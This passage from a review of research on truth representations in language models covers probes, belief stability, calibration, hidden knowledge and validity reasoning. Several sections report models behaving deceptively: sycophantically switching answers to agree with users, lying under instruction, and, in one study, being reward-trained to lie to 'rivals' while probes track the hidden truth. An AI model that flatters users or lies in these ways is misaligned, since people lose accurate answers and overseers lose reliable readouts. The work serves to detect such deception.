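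Irrelevant text also had a large effect. On the science questions, replacing the premise with random characters moved the probability 0.68 times as much as the relevant premise did, and an unrelated sentence moved it 0.79 times as much. These ratios count changes in either direction, so some of the effect may be noise. Training the probes with premises lowered the ratios to 0.51 and 0.61, still far from the ideal of 0.

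Schouten and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-13B uses this signal when it draws on context by shifting the hidden states of affirmed science premises along the truth direction, towards false. The probability of hypotheses that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, while the probability of contradicted hypotheses rose. Both would have fallen if the shift had just carried over to the rest of the text, so a premise's position along the truth direction affects what the model infers from it.

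In later layers, the signal in a version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct than the signal in the base version did. This training may make a model more likely to represent claims in its prompt as true, even when they conflict with its own knowledge.

### Irrelevant context, redefined truth and unusual wording

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned sensitivity to context into a score for individual beliefs. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but has not ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is then less secure, although the two look equally strong in isolation. For a believed statement *P*, the score is

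γ(*P*) = the share of other statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*.

Here *x* ranges over everything in the dataset that the model does not disbelieve, and *t* is the lowest probability among the statements the probe classifies as believed. To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), the researchers ran sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" through the model and trained a probe on the hidden states.

The median of the 12 chat models' average scores was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for what drugs treat. Most statements about one city have no bearing on another city, so a good reasoner should score close to 1. The shortfall therefore probably comes more from irrelevant context than from conflicts between beliefs. The score still helps predict behaviour. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more on average than others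 with similar probabilities when a user repeatedly challenged them.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) changed which statements counted as true. They added two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers first trained probes on 21 models to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained them with one of these groups relabelled as true. The median share of true statements that the retrained probes no longer accepted was below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for definitions.

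The models' answers changed much more. When 100 statements with invented names came before a question, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities it had previously accepted. With fictional statements, the share was between 17% and 27%.

The two tests measure different things, so they don't show that the models' internal beliefs are stable and only their answers are fragile. Relabelling changes the probe but not the hidden states, so the small shifts show that a boundary can include the invented cities without excluding many real ones. They don't show what happens inside a model that has just read a hundred invented statements, and Schouten and colleagues' results suggest that its hidden states would change too. The change in answers may also have been reasonable, since a model could infer from a list of invented places that the next one is invented too.

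Wording matters even when the context stays the same. Haller and colleagues, whose probes did worse on typos, translations and Yoda's word order, found that the models' direct judgments also got worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, those judgments deteriorated faster than the probes' scores as the text became less predictable. Performance fell more on multiple-choice questions from academic exams than on simple true-or-false statements. It held up well in sociology and marketing but declined sharply in world history, and subjects with more predictable text were not generally more robust.

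Negation was an exception, since a non-linear probe trained on negated statements separated true from false about as well as one trained on the originals. But the dependence on familiar wording doesn't favour the explanation that the signal follows the speaker, because putting a statement in Yoda's word order doesn't change what the speaker claims.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user and pretending to be dishonest

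The most direct comparison of truth with a speaker's attitude is in Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They started with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
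| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" describes acceptable behaviour. |

The main model was the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of that kind and also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. This is good evidence for a shared signal, but the signal doesn't strictly follow real-world truth, because probes trained on ordinary facts also separated true claims about fiction, such as Frodo's story, from false ones. The probes seem to detect whether a claim is right within its setting.

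Ying and colleagues then tested sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an introduction in which a user claimed expertise and stated an answer. The model changed its original answer in 8.5% of cases. They paired these cases with ones in which the user stated the model's original answer and the model kept it. On these cases, probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

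A signal for what the user treats as true would produce this result, because the model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair and such a signal would score them equally. A signal for what the model itself had judged correct should have separated the two halves. The format may also have contributed, because the answers were letters such as "(A)" rather than complete statements, but it can't explain why base models did better on such data. Probes trained on four of the five kinds (without ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Post-training therefore seems to separate agreeing with a user from other kinds of falsehood. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only when the probes were constrained more strongly.

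In the other difficult test, a true or false statement followed the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Ying and colleagues counted the false statements as honest, because they did what the user had asked, and the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths again scored near chance, so they tracked neither. Probes trained with the instruction had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so they tended to rank false statements above true ones. Some of the ordinary truth signal must therefore survive the instruction, although a probe trained without the instruction doesn't recover it.

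In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told chat models to label statements incorrectly and examined how this changed their hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, while Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction and stayed at 92%. Linear probes could predict from the hidden states of Llama and Gemma whether the answer would be "True" or "False", under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions alike. Long and colleagues infer that the models keep the facts and reverse the answer in later layers.

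The probes can't establish whether the signal follows the truth of the statement or the answer the model will give. When a model reverses its answers, "the answer will be False" and "the statement is true" become the same label, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other. Long and colleagues found that the deceptive instruction changed the hidden states most in the early to middle layers, while honest and neutral instructions produced very similar hidden states. But they averaged over true and false statements before comparing, so the change may largely represent the instruction itself.

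### A truth probe that fails while the truth remains

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed a game in which the truth can differ from the answer the model is supposed to give. The prompt states a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and then someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | True value | Answer the model should give |
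|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the two labels are always equal, so the data can't determine whether the probe detects the truth or the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the labels are always opposite, so for the same probe

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0 in rival conversations is therefore also a perfect detector of the required answer. Such a score doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it, though people usually interpret it that way.

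Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states, so those states still encoded the true value. The second set of probes had about twice as much training data, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

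The prompt states the "truth" in this game, so the probe might only be reading a stored copy of it. In a variation, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers under a rule that could point either way. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. When the prompt stated the value, the probe could read it by layer 4. This is evidence that the model computes the value, although it lied in only some of these conversations.

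A second problem is that training a new probe for each prompt can exaggerate the differences between prompts. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of instructions about deceiving rivals and trained a new probe for each. In conversations with rivals, these probes had AUROCs ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once with another instruction and left unchanged, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same versions. For one version, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. Most of the apparent effect of the instructions came from training a new probe each time.

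These results suggest a different interpretation of some probe failures in other studies. On ordinary facts, an honest speaker would say what is true, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either the truth or what the speaker would say. If the probe fails on lies, the model may still represent the truth along another direction.

### One general signal or several local ones

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, and it performed well on every one, including sycophantic lying and the dishonest prompt. They take this to show that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind of statement doesn't isolate it. The alternative is that models have several signals, each for a different kind of statement or situation.

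The success of the joint probe is weaker evidence for a general signal than it appears. Let **a** be the direction in which truth moves the hidden state for one kind of statement, and **b** the direction for another. A probe trained on the first kind points along **a** and transfers to the second only if **a** · **b** is positive. A probe trained on both points roughly along **a** + **b**, and truth raises its score by

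**a** · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² + **a** · **b**

for the first kind and by |**b**|² + **a** · **b** for the second. If the two signals have nothing in common, **a** · **b** is 0, but both increases are still positive. Two separate signals at (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, give a joint probe along (1, 1) that works for both. With thousands of dimensions and only a few datasets, such a combination is usually easy to find. A better test would train the probe on all datasets but one and test it on the one left out.

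On the dishonest prompt, the joint probe learned to give false statements the label that true ones have elsewhere. It therefore comes closer to detecting whether the model is saying what the situation calls for, and can't be a pure detector of truth about the world.

Transfer between the five kinds of truth is evidence for a general signal, because no probe had been trained on the kind it was tested on. The near-chance results on sycophantic answers are evidence for local signals, as is one of Jayabahu's tests. In that test, a probe trained on both allies and rivals with stated values fell to an AUROC as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the value, while a new probe reached 1.000.

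Ying and colleagues think that directions of every degree of generality coexist. To show this, they trained a probe on all datasets, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process. The first direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 on each dataset, and the next few also worked across datasets, so no single direction contained all of the shared information. After removing these and some less general directions, they still found directions that worked on one dataset and were near chance on the others. This is good evidence for local information, but the shared directions could still be sums of local ones, as in the example above.

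They also report that the similarity between two probes' directions almost perfectly predicts how well one transfers to the other's dataset (R² = 0.98). Their measure is

**w**_A · Σ**w**_B / √((**w**_A · Σ**w**_A)(**w**_B · Σ**w**_B)),

where **w**_A and **w**_B are the probes' weights and Σ records how the hidden states in the test data vary together. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a successful probe will naturally succeed as well, so the result describes the pattern of transfer more than it explains it.

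Steering experiments give some evidence for local signals. In Llama-8B, Ying and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to a factual question to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the hidden states along directions specific to one dataset raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small, equivalent to multiplying the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93. The factual questions also suit directions learned from factual statements, whereas the general direction was trained partly on sycophantic answers. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more.

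Jayabahu found a similar mismatch between reading and steering in a model instructed to lie to rivals. On trials where the true value was 1, pushing the model along the direction learned from conversations with both allies and rivals varied the share of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%. The direction learned from allies alone was much worse for reading the truth, but pushing along it varied the share between 16% and 93%. Each push was the same on every trial, so it may only have made the model favour the answer 1. Still, in both studies, the direction that gave the broadest readout of truth had little useful influence on what the model said.

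## Whether models register that their own answers are wrong

In the experiments described so far, the probes mostly classified statements chosen by researchers, who often made the false ones by swapping in another country or word. A model's own mistakes are harder to detect. A model usually assigns a high probability to the wrong answers it gives, so whatever led it to write "Lima is in Chile" may also lead it to represent that sentence as true. If the model never learned where Lima is, its hidden states can at most show uncertainty.

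A model can also encode the right answer but give a wrong one. It writes one token at a time, and a common association can outweigh a rarer fact. Post-training adds other causes, such as a tendency to agree with mistaken users. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a study in which OpenAI argued that most tests encourage guessing because they score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini seemed more accurate than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

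### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration depends on how the probabilities compare with the facts, whereas coherence only requires the probabilities to be consistent with one another.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If it gives every answer a 0.6 probability of being right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the probabilities don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, so their AUROC is 0.5. If it gives the six right answers 0.9 and the four wrong ones 0.8, the AUROC is 1, but the model is overconfident because its average probability is 0.86 and it is right only 60% of the time. The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability and *y* is 1 for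 a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the score is 0.24 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models with up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. In one method, the model answered a question, then read its answer and judged whether it was true. The score was the probability it gave to "True". With solved examples in the prompt, answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. Without examples, most scores were close to 0.5. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, which fits the idea that a model's own mistakes are especially hard for it to detect.

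In the other method, the researchers fine-tuned a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on completing stories and 0.62 on mathematical word problems. Its calibration was often poor on tasks other than trivia. Adding relevant information to the prompt could change the prediction. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the predicted chance of success rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

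### Stated confidence in current models

Outside researchers can't read the hidden states of most leading models, so they usually ask the models how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded their stated probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, while five models did worse than the guesser, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 0.367. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, nearly matching the best models, but was right only 70.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Because confident right answers also lower the Brier score, this suggests that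 the person was better at judging which answers might be wrong.

Calibration and ranking diverged more clearly in a test on unsolved mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%.

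| Stated chance | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The probabilities were far too high, but they still helped to identify the problems the model could solve (AUROC 0.71). This figure is rough because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof.

Models also vary greatly in how often they admit ignorance. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* describes results from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of 6,000 factual questions. When GPT-5.5 didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one in 86% of cases, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reported 4.2% for a Google model on an updated version of the test, though the versions may not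 be comparable. These differences probably reflect both how companies train their models to respond and what the models can detect, so a confident wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has no internal sign of the error.

### Where in an answer the signal sits

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer was right. They used free-form answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Earlier work had usually read the hidden state at the last token. Orgad and colleagues instead read it at the words that determine whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They used a language model to find these words.

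The table gives AUROCs for the chat version of Mistral-7B on trivia, on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics. The first row uses only the lowest probability the model gave to any token of the exact answer, without a probe.

| Source of the score | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
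| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Reading the signal at the exact answer instead of the last token raised the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.18. In the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the gain was only 0.02 on trivia but 0.13 on mathematics. The signal was already strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model began its response, and peaked at the answer. Part of the signal therefore can't concern the answer, because it appears before the model has written one.

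### Training on one dataset or many

The probes transferred poorly between kinds of task. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but the researchers had replaced any score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score so that reversed signals would also count. With this change, even pure noise usually scores slightly above 0.5. The probes rarely beat the model's output probabilities on a new dataset, which is a more informative comparison. The main exceptions were transfers between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill.

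A probe trained on one dataset may learn only that dataset's peculiarities, even if a more general signal exists. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by varying the training data. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the chat version of Llama-2-7B using only TruthfulQA, the collection of questions about misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

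They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three other kinds: answering short questions, summarising and completing sentences. Average accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means. Asking the model to judge the answers gave 65%. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples. This makes sense if each dataset has its own misleading cues, because more examples from the same dataset only repeat those cues, and adding a different dataset makes them less useful.

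Unlike the success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe, this result comes from kinds of task left out of training, so it is evidence that some tasks share a signal. An accuracy of about 70% still leaves much of the difference between right and wrong answers unexplained.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about a model's own mistakes. The wrong answers came from the datasets or from GPT models, so the probes were again classifying text from another source. In datasets where GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers and people wrote the right ones, the probes might partly detect GPT-4's style. Style can't explain all of their accuracy, because the difference-of-means probe was still 60% to 73% accurate on sentence completion, where the datasets supplied both endings.

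### Right answers that models seldom or never give

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored highest, to compare the signal with what a model writes. This helped little when the model already answered correctly most of the time, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong. In one such group, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half of the time and the right answer at least once. For these questions, the probe often scored the right answer highest even though the model repeatedly gave the wrong one.

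Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a measure of knowledge. For each question, they compared every right answer with every wrong one:

*K* = the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer has the higher score.

They calculated *K* with scores from a linear probe and with three scores from the model's output: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer true when asked. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher *K* than every output score.

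One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and its probability of calling each answer true ranked five. The probe ranked all eight correctly, although it gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.47 and "Volvo" 0.08. A cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected both right answers, so this counts as knowledge only in the sense that the right answers ranked above the wrong ones.

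The study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each one, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher *K* than the best output score for all three models and all four subjects, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This seems unlikely to be an artefact of adding the correct answers. The probe was trained on pairs that matched the model's preferred answer, when it was right, with a wrong answer sampled more randomly. If the probe had learned to score answers by how probable they were, it would most likely have scored probable answers higher, which would have counted against an answer the model did not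 produce.

This knowledge has limited practical use. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### Unused knowledge or difficult questions

A probe can predict a model's mistakes without encoding any right answers, because it may only detect which questions are hard. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right. A probe that gives every answer to an easy question a score of 1 and every answer to a hard question a score of 0 would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

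Kadavath and colleagues recognised this problem and compared two models, A and B, trained on different text. If the predictions reflected only how hard the questions were in general, both models should have been more confident about the same group of questions. Instead, each was slightly more confident about the questions that only it answered correctly. Model A's predictions averaged 0.46 for the questions only A answered correctly and 0.41 for those only B did. Model B's averaged 0.48 for its own group and 0.41 for A's. The predictions therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

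*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's hidden states predict its success better than the question's text does. For six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it compared a text-based predictor with a difference-of-means probe at the end of the question, both trained on trivia. On new trivia questions, the text-based predictor did better for five of the six models, so a probe's success on a single dataset is poor evidence of self-knowledge. On other factual questions, the probe nearly always did better. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, compared with 0.67 for the text-based predictor. On mathematical word problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

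The probe must therefore detect something that the text-based predictor misses, perhaps how familiar the model is with a name. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" also had especially low scores, which suggests that the direction reflects confidence. But a signal read before the answer exists can't show that the model encodes the right answer. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's awareness of the question from its awareness of its own state. For example, a dataset that labels certain questions as unanswerable for everyone tests only awareness of the question.

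The control that separates the two explanations is to compare answers to the same question. If the score of answer *a* to question *q* is

*s*(*q*, *a*) = *d*(*q*) + *t*(*q*, *a*),

where *d* reflects only the question's difficulty and *t* depends on the answer, then the difference between a right and a wrong answer is

*s*(*q*, right) − *s*(*q*, wrong) = *t*(*q*, right) − *t*(*q*, wrong).

The measure *K* and the choice among 30 answers both compare answers to the same question, so difficulty alone can't explain those results. The probes must have detected something about the answers.

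It is less clear whether the model fails to express this information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a test in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked 1,200 times whether a proposed conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered "yes" every time and was right in half of the cases, while a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. But the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. Correcting the model's bias towards "yes" with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 and the output scores 0.98. Most of the information that seemed hidden was therefore available in the output scores.

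A constant bias towards "yes" can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because it also cancels when answers to the same question are compared. A more serious problem for research on freely written answers is that Villuri and colleagues also found that, on such answers, a classifier using ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat the probes on new data. Even among answers to the same question, a probe could use cues in the text, for instance by favouring a name that also appears in the question, such as "Volvo".

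To remove such cues, Villuri and colleagues designed a task in which an ant follows a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Every wrong position was the right answer to another problem, and a probe given only the position did no better than chance. On short paths, a probe of the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output scores. On longer paths, which the model mostly couldn't follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden states can contain more information about an answer's correctness than the output does, even without cues in the answer's text, but the advantage was modest and nearly disappeared on problems the model mostly couldn't solve.

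## Whether models can tell that a conclusion follows

As the arguments about Lima and Paris showed, a valid argument can have a false conclusion and an invalid one a true conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested whether models keep validity and truth apart. They used syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion each relate two categories using words such as "all", "some" or "no". Two of their examples are:

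| | Valid, false conclusion | Invalid, true conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | All canines are cats. | No dogs are cats. |
| Second premise | All canines are dogs. | No canines are cats. |
| Conclusion | Some dogs are cats. | Some dogs are canines. |

The argument on the left is valid because if every canine were both a cat and a dog, some dogs would be cats (assuming that canines exist). Its conclusion is false, which is possible only because a premise is false too. The argument on the right is invalid, even though all three statements are true. Its premises are only about what dogs and canines are not, and replacing "canines" with "fish" leaves them true but makes the conclusion false.

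Validity and truth often go together in everyday arguments, so a test needs cases like these, where they conflict, to show which one a model is judging. In this research, a conclusion is "plausible" if it is true in the actual world, and a "content effect" is the influence of plausibility on judgments of validity.

### Content effects in people and early models

Psychologists have long documented content effects in people. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave three kinds of new problems to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5.

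On the simplest problems, both people and models usually chose the conclusion that followed from the premise over the plausible one. For example, if puddles are bigger than seas, it follows that seas are smaller than puddles. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when plausibility supported the right answer, mainly because they tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most models depended more on whether the argument was valid.

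The third problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, a person has to turn over the D and the 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16. Three of the five models also did significantly better with realistic rules, and the models were generally more accurate than the human participants.

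Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the effect from people's faulty arguments in the training text, or that it may help them predict text that is mostly believable. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that training text contains too few valid arguments with false premises for models to learn the difference between validity and truth. Neither paper tests these explanations by changing the training data.

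### Measuring the effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues assembled 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible combinations of premises, 27 of which have a valid conclusion. The terms came from ten sets of related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the syllogisms had plausible conclusions and half had implausible ones. Ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters labeled each argument valid or invalid. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on the test portion when it answered directly.

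| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The content effect is the average advantage that a helpful conclusion gives. For valid arguments, a plausible conclusion helps, and for invalid ones, an implausible conclusion does:

CE = ½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = ½ (0.391 + 0.305) = 0.348.

The content effect would be 0 for a model that ignored plausibility and 1 for one that judged only by plausibility. By this measure, Qwen2.5-32B was clearly biased, but it was also sensitive to logic, since it rejected about two thirds of the invalid arguments with true conclusions.

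Writing out a chain of thought first reduced the model's content effect to 0.096 and raised its overall accuracy from 81.6% to 94.6%. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014 (or 0.017, according to the paper's appendix). Across all ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with a chain of thought. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect for direct answers and stayed at about 0.06 with a chain of thought.

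*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a 2026 research competition on this problem, which rewarded systems for combining high accuracy with a low content effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a strong content effect in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. That team had the model translate each syllogism into formulas, then passed them to a logic prover, whose result depends only on their form. The team also found that, with such a small test set, the competition's score was so sensitive that it could heavily penalise an accurate system with little bias.

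### How models represent validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the hidden state of the last token before the answer. They used the difference-of-means method that Marks and Tegmark had used to find truth directions. At each layer, they computed a validity direction as the difference between the mean hidden states for arguments the model classified as valid and those it classified as invalid. They computed a plausibility direction the same way, from single statements the model classified as true or false.

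The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity in the two main models was between 0.53 and 0.64 in the late layers, where pushing along them reliably changed the answers (one passage of the paper gives 0.48 as the lower end). For comparison, directions for whether a request is harmful and for whether one term is more general than another had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

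Each direction could also change judgments of the other kind. The researchers pushed the hidden state along a direction, away from the model's original answer, and counted how often the answer flipped. A plausibility direction, which came from single statements rather than arguments, could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and a validity direction could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, these pushes flipped more than three quarters of the answers at one or more layers, and in the tenth they flipped about half.

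Greater similarity also went with greater bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 0.056 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity.

These results fit the idea that models confuse validity with truth, but they could also arise because the directions partly represent the answer the model is about to give. The researchers found the directions by taking hidden states from just before the model answered and sorting them by its answers. The control tasks don't rule this out, because "valid" and "true" are close in meaning and the control tasks' answers are not.

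The similarity between the directions also can't fully explain the content effect, because a chain of thought greatly reduced the effect but left the similarity about the same. The model may usually have settled the question in its written reasoning before it reached its final answer.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They averaged the hidden states over all the validity questions, subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions, and added 1.5 times this difference to the model's hidden states while it judged arguments. At the best layer, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, so its mistakes no longer depended much on plausibility. Its accuracy barely changed (81.6% before, 82.2% after).

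The intervention reduced the content effect in Qwen3-14B from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper also reports that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but 96.7% is also the model's chain-of-thought score in another table, so it may be a copying error. Because the two tasks had different prompts, adding the difference between them may just strengthen the instruction to judge validity, rather than separate two concepts.

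*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Linear probes detected both validity and plausibility best in the third quarter of the layers. The researchers then steered the models using the difference between hidden states that had led to right and wrong judgments. Steering at the best fixed strength raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 58% to 74%, but no fixed strength helped Llama-3.2-3B. Steering that model in one direction made it more accurate on valid arguments, and steering it in the opposite direction made it more accurate on invalid ones, as would happen if steering mainly made one of the two answers more likely.

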